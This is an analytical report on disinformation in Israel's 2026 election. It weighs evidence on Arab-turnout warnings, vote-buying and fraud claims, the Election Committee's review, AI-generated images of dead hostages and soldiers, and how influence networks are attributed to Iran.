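On election day, 17 March 2015, with Likud behind in the final opinion polls, Netanyahu said in a Facebook video that Arab voters were going to the polls "in droves" and that left-wing organisations were bringing them in buses. Likud won 30 seats, six more than its nearest rival. The 2026 posts also used crowds and buses, and i24NEWS presented them as a revival of Netanyahu's 2015 phrase.

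Netanyahu's warning was closer to the truth in 2026 than in 2015. Arab turnout in 2015 had risen from the previous election but was still about eight points below the national figure, while in 2026 it seems to have been slightly above it. But his evidence was worse in 2026. The 2015 video showed him talking, so viewers could see that they had only his word for it, whereas in 2026 he shared what looked like a photograph.

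Netanyahu at first defended the 2015 video, telling an American interviewer that he had been trying to mobilise his own voters, not to stop anyone else from voting. Six days after the election, he apologised at his residence to representatives of Arab and other minority communities, saying he knew his words had hurt Arab citizens. The Joint List's leaders did not accept the apology. Cornwell notes that Netanyahu used similar warnings in previous campaigns and that opponents accused him of racism.

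### The charge of racism and the question of good faith

Arab politicians made the same accusation in 2026. Sami Abu Shehadeh, the leader of Balad, a party in the Joint List, wrote on X about "inciting messages from the petty racists, Ben-Gvir, Netanyahu, and their partners". Abu Shehadeh added that long queues should please anyone who believed in democracy. Tibi said that a strong Arab vote would "pave the way for an alternative government".

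Netanyahu's 2015 defence is also the best one available for the 2026 posts. He had real political disagreements with the Arab parties and opposed Eisenkot's possible reliance on them, and Tibi's remark shows that the stakes were real.

But the posts went beyond the Arab parties and their policies by presenting citizens standing in line to vote as the danger and identifying them by ethnicity. A warning about a possible coalition would not need a picture of a crowd, especially one with women in niqabs, which most Arab women in Israel don't wear. Playing the call to prayer from cars is harder to defend, because it used the sound of a religion as the threat. The witnesses' account doesn't establish whether Likud's campaign sent the cars.

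The Joint List separately complained that a picture of huge crowds could persuade some Arab voters that turnout was already high enough and that they needn't vote. Haberler's *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026) ("Joint List accuses Netanyahu of sharing an AI-generated fake image"), a Turkish news story, also describes the picture as meant to mislead Arab voters. But Netanyahu was writing mainly for Likud supporters, so discouraging Arab voters was more likely a possible side effect than the purpose.

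Netanyahu may have believed that the picture was real. It came with a television channel's report, it matched what other reporters were seeing, and someone running a campaign account on election day has little time to examine a picture. Channel 14 has less of an excuse, because checking pictures is part of a newsroom's job and the channel had already had to explain the fake clip of Yoav Gallant. Netanyahu's staff also knew how easily someone could make a fake picture. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu shares AI-generated image of nuked Tel Aviv* (2026) reported that two days earlier he had shared an AI-generated picture of a nuclear explosion in the city. That doesn't show that his staff made or recognised the Sakhnin fake.

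An honest mistake is most plausible in the first few hours. After the Joint List publicly accused him of using a fabricated crowd picture, with hours of voting left, his office had a reason to check every crowd picture he had shared. It could have started with a few phone calls to Sakhnin or Rahat.

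## Were ballots spoiled or votes bought?

While Netanyahu was warning about Arab turnout, he and others also spread stories of cheating. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone spoiled ballot slips on a large scale or bought enough votes to change the result. But police arrested people over envelopes of cash, and the Central Elections Committee corrected parts of the count, so some of the false stories resemble real events.

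### The damaged slips

Kahan reported that Netanyahu shared a Channel 14 report of damaged right-wing ballot slips, which came with a call for the public to check their slips. The Committee quickly answered that it had found no systematic damage.

The final count provides a second test. If many voters had used defaced slips without noticing, counters would have rejected more votes than usual. They rejected 0.45% of votes, or about two per polling station, compared with about 0.6% in 2022. This test doesn't capture voters who noticed the damage and took another slip, but they lost only a few seconds. It also doesn't capture anyone who found their party's slips gone and voted for another party, although voters can ask the panel for more slips or write the party's letters on a blank one.

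Even if all 25,971 invalid votes had been spoiled votes for the right, they would have been worth little more than half a seat on average. The last seat was so close that about 5,700 more votes for the two ultra-Orthodox parties would have taken it from the Arab lists, but Netanyahu's bloc would still not have had a majority.

### The truck and the envelopes

FakeReporter found no basis for the Telegram story that senior Ra'am figures had brought voters a truck with 8 million shekels in cash.

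Police did investigate a real case involving cash in envelopes, but it was much smaller. On the night before the vote, police in the Negev arrested three men on suspicion of planning to pay people to vote for Ra'am. Tamari (2026) reported in *3 arrested in Negev election bribery probe as police seize cash* that officers had found ballot slips and envelopes containing tens of thousands of shekels at the men's homes. Police did not accuse Ra'am's leaders of involvement. They later arrested four more people, including three school principals.

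The truck story involved at least 80 times as much money as police reported, and it blamed the party's leadership instead of local activists. At 400 shekels a vote, the price given in one disputed account from Rahat, the story's 8 million shekels would buy 20,000 votes, enough to change who won the closest seat. The cash that police reported would buy fewer than 250.

The real case also weakened within days. ynet's *Election bribery and foreign interference* (2026) reported that a judge ordered the release of one of the three men, a doctor, and criticised the police, who could not explain why he should stay under house arrest or off the internet. A second suspect was also free without conditions by 2 November, according to Curiel's *בוטל מעצר הבית של חשוד נוסף* ("House arrest lifted for another suspect", 2026). Officials told the Israeli broadcaster N12 that an indictment was unlikely and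 that the suspects had explained where the money came from.

N12 also reported that the tip to the police had come from Ido Norden, Netanyahu's chief of staff. The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu's chief of staff provided intel. leading to arrests in Ra'am vote bribery case* (2026) relayed both reports. Netanyahu cited the arrests on election day as a reason for right-wing voters to turn out. Ra'am complained to the Committee and called the arrests an attempt by Itamar Ben-Gvir, the minister in charge of the police, to suppress Arab voting. Netanyahu was using an accusation that his own office had helped to start and that no court had yet tested. A tip from a political rival can still be accurate, though, and the police did find cash.

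### Money from abroad

On 29 October Justice Noam Sohlberg, the Committee's chair, separately urged the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, to investigate suspicions that Qatar had sent money to influence the vote. Election officials called the intelligence "solid", according to ynet's *Election chief urges probe as Qatar suspected of funneling tens of millions* (2026). The inquiry also covered Turkey. Mansour Abbas, leader of the Ra'am party, denied any involvement and welcomed the investigation.

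Likud grouped this inquiry and the Negev arrests together as "Ra'am-gate". ynet noted that the police were handling one case and the Shin Bet the other, and that neither agency had found a link between the cases.

On 17 November Sohlberg published a statement agreed with David Zini, the head of the Shin Bet. It described many suspicions but, at that stage, no evidence that anyone had paid voters on a scale that could affect the result. Ettinger (2026) reported in *זיני עדכן את סולברג בממצאי החקירה* ("Zini updated Sohlberg on the investigation's findings") that the inquiry would now focus on subversion and foreign influence, which the statement placed outside the core of the voting process.

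About a week before the joint statement, Sohlberg took the unusual step of calling in the officers on the case, from the police and from Zini's own agency, the Shin Bet, to hear their views. They told him that their findings did not support a reasonable suspicion of skewed results in Arab communities. Zimuky (2026), in *הפגישה החריגה שיזם סולברג* ("The unusual meeting that Sohlberg initiated"), reported that this contradicted Zini's position. Sohlberg therefore already knew the investigators' view when he agreed to the statement's more cautious wording.

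Foreign money may therefore have entered the campaign, and the inquiry was still open in late November. Paying for propaganda or for help getting people to the polls would be different from paying voters, and the investigators had not found vote buying on a significant scale.

### Sheikh Tarif's message

The X account "Melukadim News" falsely reported that Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif had told Israel's Druze to vote Likud, but it didn't allege any fraud. It distorted his old message thanking Netanyahu for helping Druze in Syria.

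Such thanks were unsurprising. In July 2025 Israel bombed Syrian government forces during fighting around the Druze city of Suwayda and said it was protecting the Druze there, and many Israeli Druze have relatives in Syria. But thanking a prime minister is not the same as telling people to vote for his party, and a religious leader may have good reason to stay friendly with any government.

Fact-checkers had already debunked the story, but the account could still use it on election day, when a Druze voter had only a few hours to find the correction. The number of people who saw it there is unknown. A recount could not have detected any effect, because a vote for Likud is valid even if the voter was influenced by a false endorsement.

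### Was turnout in Arab towns impossible?

Yair Netanyahu helped to spread the claim that turnout in Arab towns was too high to be real. The claim was based on an actual rise in Arab turnout, to around 80%.

The national figures make large-scale ballot stuffing hard to believe. If the ten points of Arab turnout above the highest pre-election polls were fake, somebody would have had to add about 125,000 votes. Israel's 12,018 regular polling stations had an average of 610 registered voters each, so the country's 1.25 million Arab voters would fill about 2,050 of them. That is roughly 60 false votes per station, all added in front of a panel from rival parties and an election-integrity inspector. Likud and the Religious Zionist Party had also sent about 2,000 observers to Arab polling stations, according to Channel 14, or nearly one per station.

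This doesn't rule out fraud at a few stations, and those need checking one by one. The figures below are invented to show how such a check works. They describe a station in an Arab town where 93% of registered voters appear to have voted.

| Check | Hypothetical figures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the register | 558 votes, 600 names | High but possible |
| Neighbouring stations | 82% turnout on average | 66 more votes than at the neighbours' rate |
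| The 2022 election | 65% here, 54% at the neighbours | The same 11-point gap four years earlier |
| Invalid votes | 2 | Close to the 2.5 expected at the national rate |
| Envelopes | 558, the same as the number of marked names | No sign of extra envelopes in the box |
| Panel and observers | Members from rival parties signed the form | No objection on the day |

The comparison with neighbouring stations looks the most suspicious. If each of the 600 people decided independently and had an 82% chance of voting, the expected number of votes would be 492, with a standard deviation of about 9. A count of 558 is seven standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance. But people don't decide independently, because relatives often live on the same streets, appear on the same register and go to vote together. Turnout therefore varies much more between real stations than this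 calculation predicts.

If the 2022 figures show a gap of the same size, that suggests a lasting local cause, such as a large family with a candidate on one of the lists. It could also mean that the same people cheated in both elections. To tell which, an investigator would have to open the register and compare the marked names with records of deaths and of people who were abroad on election day.

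A low number of invalid votes is weaker evidence of ballot stuffing. Someone who stuffs a ballot box has no reason to add spoiled slips, so a station with many false votes may have unusually few invalid ones. But at the national rate, about 8% of stations this size with no fraud would have no invalid votes. Ten neighbouring stations with none would be much harder to explain by chance.

### What the Committee checked

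Israel National News' *Election results upheld after unprecedented review* (2026) describes the Committee's own review. Over six working days, about 250 public-service lawyers and the Committee's staff checked the official forms from 9,069 polling stations, 75% of the regular ones, compared with 5,100 stations after the 2022 election. At 350 stations they examined the voting materials in depth, including ballot slips and registers where necessary.

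The Committee chose which stations to check partly based on complaints. Parties sent in 2,452 inquiries about 1,350 stations, and the public sent 1,239 complaints about 750. The Committee also picked stations at random and used statistical tests to look for unusual voting patterns. On 4 November it announced that it had found nothing that compromised the integrity of the election or changed the outcome.

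The random sample matters because parties complain mostly about places where their opponents do well, so the Committee would learn little about other stations from a review based only on complaints. The review's weakness is that it mostly checked forms. Comparing numbers on a form can reveal a typing error or an extra envelope, but not a voter who used somebody else's identity card or took money. The 350 detailed examinations could catch some impersonation, while the police are responsible for investigating bribery.

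The Committee made corrections where the records required them. Baruch (2026), in *Nearly 1,000 votes deducted from Arab parties*, reported that the checks had removed 968 votes from those parties. His source was a Committee member from Agudat Yisrael, an ultra-Orthodox party in Netanyahu's bloc. The 968 votes were about 0.1% of the Arab lists' total, and one eighth of the 7,700 they could have lost before a seat changed hands. An official who writes a total on the wrong line can also cause a deduction, so a deduction doesn't prove fraud. Without the matching figures for other parties, it isn't clear whether Arab towns had more errors than elsewhere.

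### One video, three stories

Some of the later evidence for vote buying came from party observers. In *שלוש פעמים פרסם ״דסק התחקירים״* ("Three times the 'investigations desk' published"), an article for the Israeli investigative site HaMakom, Zommer (2026) followed one phone video from the yard of a Rahat school used as a polling station. The video shows a white plastic table, a few young men sitting beside it and a sheikh standing behind them.

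Channel 14 broadcast the video on 29 October under the title "polling-station terror". A witness, whom the channel identified as an observer, said a man with a gun had offered him and a companion 800 shekels, 400 each, to vote for Ra'am. On 1 November the right-wing organisation Ad Kan published the same video with an account from a supposed member of the polling station's panel. In that account, the offer was for voting for the Joint List and involved fuel cards, and the man with the gun was one of 50 Bedouin facing two Jews. A later Channel 14 title put the offer at 600 shekels, for "Ra'am or the Joint List".

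Zommer found that observers from Likud and the Religious Zionist Party had supplied the video. Ad Kan's version left that out and presented the witness as an official, which made him seem more neutral than he was. The video shows no offer of money, though somebody may have made one in that yard. A witness to a bribe should at least know which party he was supposed to vote for, even if fear made him misremember the sum.

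A buyer would also need a way to check the vote. Ad Kan says the men had to send a photograph of a Joint List slip in the envelope. The method is plausible, and it would leave evidence on the sender's and the recipient's phones, which police could check.

### Older claims, and the warnings before the vote

Likud had already singled out Arab polling stations in the April 2019 election, when it sent activists with about 1,200 hidden cameras to stations in Arab towns and said it wanted to prevent fraud. A public relations firm involved in the operation then boasted that it had helped push Arab turnout below 50%. The Committee's chair restricted filming for the next election, in September 2019, and a government bill to allow party cameras failed in the Knesset.

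In June 2026 Zvi Sukkot, a lawmaker from the Religious Zionist Party, said on i24NEWS that fraud at Arab polling stations had gone on for years and that cameras had drastically reduced it. The Seventh Eye called this false and wrote that past investigations had found no fraud problem specific to Arab areas. Low turnout in April 2019 doesn't support Sukkot's claim either, because the number of votes would fall whether cameras stopped fraud or frightened voters away.

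Sukkot's remark appeared in the magazine's study, which used AI and human analysis to examine broadcasts on five television channels between 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. Two of the study's 11 narratives concerned fraud. One prepared audiences to believe, if the result disappointed them, that the other side had stolen the election. The other presented Arab polling stations as especially prone to cheating. The general "stolen election" narrative appeared on all five channels, but the one about Arab stations appeared only on i24NEWS. Its absence from Channel 14 is surprising because that channel used the theme heavily after the vote. This suggests that Channel 14 took up the subject late, or at least kept it out of those hours in early summer.

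The magazine had published the list of narratives in advance, in *The False Narratives Playbook* (The Seventh Eye, 2026). The playbook's approach is "prebunking", which means showing people a weak version of a false claim and explaining the trick before they see the full version. It cautions that just warning about claims of a rigged election may not work, because such warnings can mix manipulation with "authentic concerns". The Negev arrests created that mixture. Someone who had learned to dismiss all talk of bribery as propaganda would have been wrong to dismiss the envelopes, which at least warranted a police investigation.

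The Seventh Eye also advised journalists not to treat special oversight of Arab polling stations as a legitimate subject of debate about electoral integrity. The advice is sound for oversight that singles out voters by ethnicity, but it could discourage reporting on a specific complaint from an Arab town. The Committee avoids both problems by assigning the same kind of inspector to every regular station and checking individual complaints.

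On 31 August the magazine published a more precise forecast. *קמפיין גניבת הבחירות מתחמם על הקווים* ("The stolen-election campaign is warming up on the sidelines") (Kidron, 2026) warned that the campaign could break out as soon as the polls closed and called for a plan for the following 72 hours.

### How far the claims went

On 27 October Zini called the election safe, sound and supervised in an inspiring way. The next afternoon Likud accused Arab parties of stealing it. Likud promised to give the authorities hundreds of pieces of evidence, including "thousands of envelopes" with cash and Ra'am slips. Azulay (2026), in *בהאשמה חסרת תקדים* ("In an unprecedented accusation"), listed the other allegations: threats against panel members, several voters behind the screen at once, double identities, mismatched envelope counts and the use of banned software to mobilise voters.

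The police said the same day that they had no evidence to support the claim, according to i24NEWS's *Police say no evidence supports Likud's election theft allegations* (2026). They had little time to examine a long list of allegations, so their answer carries less weight than the Committee's review a week later. But the burden of proof was on Likud, and some of its allegations were easy to check. For example, mismatched envelope counts should appear on the forms that the Committee went through.

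Zommer reported that FakeReporter counted 9,069 anti-Arab mentions on X two days after the election, 428% more than on election day, which implies about 1,700 on election day. (The Committee's review also included 9,069 polling stations, apparently by coincidence.) The count includes repeated mentions by the same accounts, so it measures how much people posted, not how many Israelis believed that Arab voters had cheated.

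On 2 November Likud tried to delay the Committee's approval of the results by asking to discuss the allegations first. Sohlberg refused, saying that the results did not depend on the consent of the outgoing Knesset's majority. Ettinger and Azulay (2026) reported in *הליכוד ביקש מידע על החשדות לפני אישור התוצאות* ("Likud sought information on the suspicions before the results were approved") that Eisenkot called the move a direct attack on democracy. The Committee published the results on schedule two days later.

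Sohlberg and Zini issued their joint statement the day before the deadline for appeals against the result. The Committee also said it would pass the complaints it had collected to investigators, but stressed that they could not affect the outcome. Likud continued to press the issue, and its director of election integrity said the party had documented more than 1,200 complaints from Arab polling stations that had gone unanswered, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Likud official alleges thousands of claims of election fraud uninvestigated* (2026). The Committee's acting director had said that staff examined every inquiry individually. Both statements could be true if the Committee checked complaints without replying to Likud about each one. Publishing its findings for each polling station would be the simplest way to settle the matter.

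## How were Shiri Bibas and other dead people used in AI election content?

FakeReporter's election-day findings included a misleading item that used the image of Shiri Bibas, an Israeli mother who died as a hostage in Gaza. Very little is publicly known about the item, including whether it was made with AI. A Likud video from July 2026 is much better documented. It was certainly AI-generated, and many viewers thought they recognised Gadi Eisenkot's dead son in it.

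### Who was Shiri Bibas?

On 7 October 2023 gunmen took Bibas, who was 32, from Kibbutz Nir Oz near the Gaza border with her sons Ariel, aged four, and Kfir, aged nearly nine months. Kfir was the youngest hostage. Attackers seized her husband, Yarden, separately and killed her parents in the same kibbutz. A video from that morning shows Bibas clutching both red-haired boys in a blanket with armed men around her. It became one of the best-known images of the attack.

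The family waited 16 months to learn for certain what had happened to Bibas and the boys. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted a statement by relatives that "our whole family has become hostages". The same story reported the captors' claim that they had treated Bibas and the boys well for more than 20 days, until an Israeli air strike killed all three. In February 2025, after a forensic examination, Israeli officials rejected this claim and said the captors had murdered the boys with their bare hands.

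Yarden came home alive that month. Hamas then handed over the boys' bodies and a third body that it said was Shiri's, but tests showed it was another woman's. Shiri's body arrived a day later. Thousands of Israelis lined the roads for the funeral on 26 February, many with orange balloons to match the boys' hair.

For many people in Israel, Shiri Bibas's image stands for the cruelty of Hamas. It is also a reminder of the state's failure, because the army reached Nir Oz only after the attackers had killed or kidnapped about a quarter of the residents and left. At the funeral her sister-in-law, Ofri Bibas, said that forgiveness would have no meaning until those failures were investigated. Netanyahu's supporters could therefore use a picture of Shiri to argue for a hard line on security, and his opponents could use it to argue that he should leave office.

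The family has objected to some uses of its story. According to the army's spokesman, Yarden wanted the whole world to know how his children had been murdered. But when Netanyahu described the killings in public, relatives asked his office to stop publicising the details.

### What is known about the election-day item?

Kahan lists "use of the likeness" of Bibas among FakeReporter's findings. The Hebrew word for likeness, *dmut*, can also mean a figure or a character. The phrase could describe an AI-generated picture, a real photograph with a false caption, or an account that used her face.

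No public information establishes what the item showed, who posted it, or which party or message it served. FakeReporter evidently considered it misleading, but its reasons are also unknown. No public response from the family or a platform is known.

All the items in FakeReporter's report other than Netanyahu's two posts had at most about 800,000 views in total, so the Bibas item can't have had more unless FakeReporter left it out of the count. Kahan mentions it separately from the posts Netanyahu shared and from the network linked to Iran, which gives no reason to blame either for it.

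The report gives no date, account or message for this fake, so outsiders can't check the finding as they can the one about the Sakhnin picture. A monitoring group may have good reason to say little about such a fake, since each new copy may hurt the family again, but it can describe a post without reprinting it.

### The Gal Eisenkot video

Gal Eisenkot, a reservist in a commando unit, died in December 2023 when a tunnel exploded in Gaza. Thousands of people, including Netanyahu, attended his funeral, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* (2026).

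Netanyahu and Likud published the video on the night of Monday 20 July 2026. It opens in a field of flowers, where an AI-generated Gadi Eisenkot runs with open arms towards a young man in a white shirt with the words "Israeli unity" on it. At the last moment Eisenkot veers away and hugs Ra'am's Mansour Abbas. Likud's point was that Eisenkot talked about unity but would form a government that depended on an Arab party.

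The video doesn't name the young man, but many people on social media said he looked like Gal, and by Tuesday the video was a national scandal. Ynetnews' *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son* collected some of the reactions. Einav Zangauker, whose son Matan spent 738 days as a hostage, wrote that at first she had imagined Gal running to his father. "That kind of hug would have warmed the heart," she added. Gil Dickmann, whose cousin Carmel Gat was murdered in captivity, replied with a photograph of Gat and the hostages killed alongside her.

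Limor Livnat, a former Likud minister, told Netanyahu that even Arthur Finkelstein would not have approved such a video about a man whose son died in a war that Netanyahu "managed and failed in". Finkelstein was the American strategist behind Netanyahu's first winning campaign, in 1996, and was famous for harsh attacks on opponents. Avi Benayahu, a former army spokesman, called the video monstrous and said it humiliated Netanyahu himself.

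Several of these people had been attacking Netanyahu for years, so their anger alone doesn't show how the wider public felt. But criticism also came from beyond his usual opponents. In an editorial published around the fast of Tisha B'Av, The Jerusalem Post called the video cruel and asked its makers, "What were you thinking?"

Netanyahu's team denied any connection with Gal. Likud then released a second version that replaced the young man with a woman but otherwise kept the same message. Netanyahu posted it and complained that "extremists online" were inventing conspiracy theories to hide that Eisenkot could not form a government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan. His adviser Jonatan Urich shared the new version, writing "For the avoidance of doubt."

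Eisenkot's party responded to the political charge with a compilation of old clips of Likud politicians praising Abbas. In one, Amichai Chikli, by then a minister, said that Abbas's "very moderate line" had impressed him. The compilation ended with the claim that Netanyahu had no government without the non-Zionist parties, a term that in Israel usually includes the ultra-Orthodox parties.

### Was the resemblance deliberate?

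The public evidence doesn't settle whether the young man was meant to be Eisenkot's son, Gal. In Likud's favour, the shirt clearly makes the young man a symbol, and the attack on Eisenkot makes sense without Gal. The second version confirms that, because its argument still works after the change. An image generator asked for a young Israeli man will also produce someone who looks like many real ones, and viewers who knew Eisenkot's history were likely to see his son in any of them.

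The scene counts against Likud because it is hard to read as anything other than a reunion. Eisenkot, one of the best-known bereaved parents in the country, runs with his arms out towards a man of about his son Gal's age. Viewers recognised Eisenkot and Abbas at once, so the makers had a tool that could reproduce real faces. That doesn't prove that they gave it a photograph of Gal, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss than it would be with a crude cartoon.

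Likud could have provided better evidence than a denial by publishing the written instructions and any reference pictures given to the AI video tool. People could then have seen whether the makers asked for "a young man in a white shirt" or uploaded a picture of a particular man. A face-recognition comparison with photographs of Gal would be weaker evidence, because a moderate match could be chance.

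Even if the resemblance was unintentional, somebody at Likud should have noticed it before publishing. Replacing the man with a woman took about a day and left the party's argument intact, so the party could easily have used her from the start. The Jerusalem Post similarly accepted in an editorial that the resemblance might have come from carelessness, but still called for a plain apology and objected to politicians "hiding behind denials" about what an AI program had produced.

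### Consent, satire and political speech

The case for requiring relatives' consent is that the dead can't respond. Eisenkot's party replied to Likud within hours, but his son Gal could not say whether he would have minded appearing in an attack on his father, and Shiri Bibas could not deny supporting a party. Their relatives are most likely to know what they would have wanted, and have to see the result.

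But a general rule that politicians need a family's consent to mention the dead would be hard to defend in this election. The war and the 7 October attack were central to the vote, and politicians can't argue honestly about either without mentioning the people who died. Under such a rule, a family could block criticism of a government or opposition it supported. Relatives also disagree, and it isn't obvious whether a widower, a parent or a sister should decide.

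Consent doesn't remove every objection either. In 2025 the parents of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, had an AI version of him give an interview about gun control. His parents had as strong a claim as anyone to speak for him, but many viewers were still disturbed because the opinions came from a computer model and he had never said those words.

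It makes more sense to distinguish showing what happened to someone from inventing something they did or said. A party that prints a real photograph of Bibas being kidnapped is using her death for political ends, and her family may hate it, but the photograph is true. A generated picture of her with a ballot slip would be a false statement about her. Parties in other countries have already used AI to invent statements by dead people. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a Golkar party politician posted an AI video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, asking people to vote for the party's candidates. In India the same year, an AI version of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, praised his son's government.

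Those two men had spent their lives in politics. Viewers knew they were dead, which weakens the charge of deception, but an invented endorsement still uses the authority of someone who can't refuse. Bibas and Gal Eisenkot were private people who became famous because of the war, so parties have less excuse for using them.

Likud's best defence of the July video is that it was satire. Nobody thought Eisenkot had really run through a field of flowers, and political cartoonists have always put rivals in absurd scenes. The charge about Eisenkot's coalition was also fair, since he did turn out to need the Arab parties. The Jerusalem Post accepted that Likud had "every right" to raise the question, but objected to imagery that evoked his son in order to hurt Eisenkot or win votes.

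A column published in August on the Israeli news site Walla, headlined *המסר מותר, הפיקסל אסור* ("The message is allowed, the pixel is forbidden"), gives a reason to be wary of policing such images too closely. It criticized the Central Elections Committee for spending hours on whether a cannon shown for a few seconds in the background of a video was an illegal use of army property, when the committee had deepfakes and bots to deal with. A committee that had to judge whether each generated face looked too much like a dead soldier would face many more such disputes, and in July public anger dealt with the problem faster.

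The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI* argued for firm enforcement of the new rules on AI in campaigns, but a label would have made little difference to the Eisenkot video. A label only shows that a scene is artificial, and the people upset by this video already knew that. Labels are more useful for a realistic fake of someone like Bibas, which viewers might believe, although an anonymous account is unlikely to add one.

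The two cases were part of a rough campaign. Three days before the vote, The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026) reported that candidates with links to war losses and hostage families were facing vile abuse and smears. Some bereaved relatives had gone into politics themselves. Opponents had to be free to criticise their policies, but could do that without using pictures of the dead.

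### What Israeli law says

Israel's Defamation Law of 1965 in principle treats defaming a dead person like defaming a living one, but it gives families little power to act quickly. Relatives can't sue for damages over something published after the death. They can only ask the state to prosecute, and prosecutors decide whether to do so.

That law would not have helped much in July. It can cover an unnamed person if the context makes clear who is meant, but the video contained nothing negative about the young man. Its target was Gadi Eisenkot, who is alive and was running for prime minister. Whether the Bibas item could count as defamation depends on what it showed her doing.

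The Privacy Protection Law of 1981 restricts the use of people's pictures, but it mainly protects the living. Close relatives can take over a claim if the person dies soon after the violation, but not if someone makes the picture years after the death. Israel's Supreme Court has also recognised a right to control the commercial use of one's name and face, in a 2004 case about the basketball player Ariel McDonald and a burger advertisement. A political party would argue that this right doesn't apply to its campaign because asking for votes isn't commerce.

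The closest precedent concerns Hannah Senesh, a Jewish parachutist executed by Hungary's pro-Nazi regime in 1944 and now a national heroine in Israel. In the 1990s Israeli state television made a drama in which a character said Senesh betrayed two comrades under torture. Her brother asked the Supreme Court to have the false line removed. The majority, led by Aharon Barak, accepted that the dignity of the dead deserves protection but ruled that freedom of expression outweighed it. Mishael Cheshin dissented.

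The ruling would help a party defend an obvious fantasy like the Likud video. It would help less with a realistic fake, because people expect invented dialogue in a television drama but may take a picture they scroll past on X as a record of a real event. A family that finds a fake on election day also has only hours to correct the story, while Senesh's defenders had years.

A complaint to the Committee is faster than a court case. In July, Sohlberg ordered Bezalel Smotrich to delete a different AI video because it misled voters, according to Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026). But the complaint against the Eisenkot video was that it was cruel, not that it misled voters.

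## What is the evidence that Iran was involved?

Iran very probably ran fake Israeli accounts in the year before the vote, but little public evidence ties it to the network in FakeReporter's election-day report. Kahan's ynet story refers to "suspicion of Iranian interference" in its subheading and "network infrastructure linked to Iran" in its opening paragraph. Neither phrase specifies which accounts or websites were involved, what they posted, how many people saw them or what tied them to Iran.

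A suspicion of Iranian involvement may rest only on content, such as posts that serve Iran's interests, while a link through infrastructure is a technical trace, such as a server or phone number that also appears in Iranian activity. Such a trace doesn't establish whether the operator was the Iranian state, a contractor, a volunteer or someone unconnected to Iran who rented the same server.

To establish who ran a network, investigators have to name a person or organisation and connect them to the accounts. American prosecutors tried to do this after voters in the 2020 US election received threatening emails sent in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. A year after the election, the prosecutors charged two named Iranians who had worked for a named company in Iran. The public evidence about the Israeli election-day network is far less specific, so the most anyone can fairly say is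 that the network is "linked to Iran".

### Fake Israelis and fake Iranians

Another network from the same day is easy to confuse with this one. Radio Farda (2026), an American-funded Persian-language broadcaster, says the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in November that fake "Iranian" accounts had urged Israelis on election day to support Netanyahu. This could mean accounts run by Iran or accounts that only pretended to be Iranian. Press TV's *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026) supports the second reading, describing hundreds of accounts "claiming to be run by Iranians". Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in showing that Netanyahu's Iranian admirers are not real.

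Shortly before the vote, Palestine News Network (2026) reported that accounts previously tied to an influence campaign against Iran were promoting Netanyahu. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) exposed a similar campaign for Citizen Lab in *We Say You Want a Revolution*. More than 50 fake X profiles used AI to urge Iranians to revolt, and the researchers judged that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible.

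It is unclear whether any of those profiles were used in the election. If FakeReporter had meant accounts like these, "linked to Iran" would be badly misleading, because the operators might be Israeli. But ynet's phrase "Iranian interference" makes it more likely that FakeReporter suspected people working for Iran.

### How investigators trace a network

Investigators usually begin with the accounts' histories. In the Citizen Lab case, the network was created in 2023 but hardly used until January 2025, after which its activity partly matched the timing of Israel's military campaign against Iran. Long dormancy suggests that accounts were prepared in advance, though people also buy old accounts. Posts timed to a military strike are better evidence if they appear before the news does, since anyone can react afterwards. Even with both clues, Fittarelli and colleagues qualified their attribution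 with "most likely".

Language is a weaker clue to Iranian involvement than it used to be. Someone who thinks in Persian may make mistakes in Hebrew that an Israeli wouldn't. Arabic text can show that the writer used a Persian keyboard, which produces different computer codes for the letters *kaf* and *ya* even where they look almost the same on screen, but people outside Iran use Persian keyboards too. And because of AI, good Hebrew no longer suggests an Israeli author. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns* (2026), published a month before the vote, points out that language models now write flawless Hebrew within seconds at almost no cost.

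Posting hours often help locate an account's operators, but they don't help tell Iran from Israel because the time difference is too small. Iran's clocks were 30 minutes ahead of Israel's for most of the campaign and 90 minutes ahead on election day, after Israel had switched to winter time. Gaps in posting during Iranian holidays and internet blackouts are more useful. An "Israeli" account that goes quiet every year for Nowruz, the Persian new year, deserves a closer look. In June 2025, a group of accounts posing as supporters of Scottish independence stopped posting during an internet blackout in Iran, which researchers took as a sign that their operators were there. But checking for gaps during blackouts can miss state operators, who may keep their internet access.

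Shared infrastructure can be nearly worthless or very strong evidence, depending on what is shared. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same hosting company, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Tehran appear to be in Tel Aviv, or the reverse. Two websites are much less likely to share a private administrator's email address by chance. Reused assets also vary in strength. A recovery phone number shared with an account already traced to Iran closely connects the two accounts, whereas a shared profile picture may have been copied by someone else. In both cases, attributing the new account to Iran depends on the earlier attribution being correct.

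Platforms such as Meta and X have data that outsiders can't see, including login IP addresses, device details, phone numbers and sometimes payment records. Since November 2025, X profiles have also shown the country where X believes the account is based, although a VPN can make this inaccurate. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages or an informant, which could identify the person running an account. They rarely publish such evidence, so the public has to trust them.

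Several weak clues can combine into stronger evidence. Suppose investigators find 100 networks of fake Israelis, and Iran runs 60 of them. A clue that appears in half of Iran's networks and a quarter of the others would appear in 30 of Iran's and 10 of the rest. A network with that clue would therefore have a 75% chance of being Iranian. A second clue of the same strength would raise the chance to about 86%, but only if the two clues are independent. Posting hours and days off are not independent, because both follow from the same work schedule.

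The starting figure of 60 matters a lot, and it comes from earlier attributions. If researchers label doubtful networks Iranian because most known networks are Iranian, the next doubtful network will seem even more likely to be Iranian.

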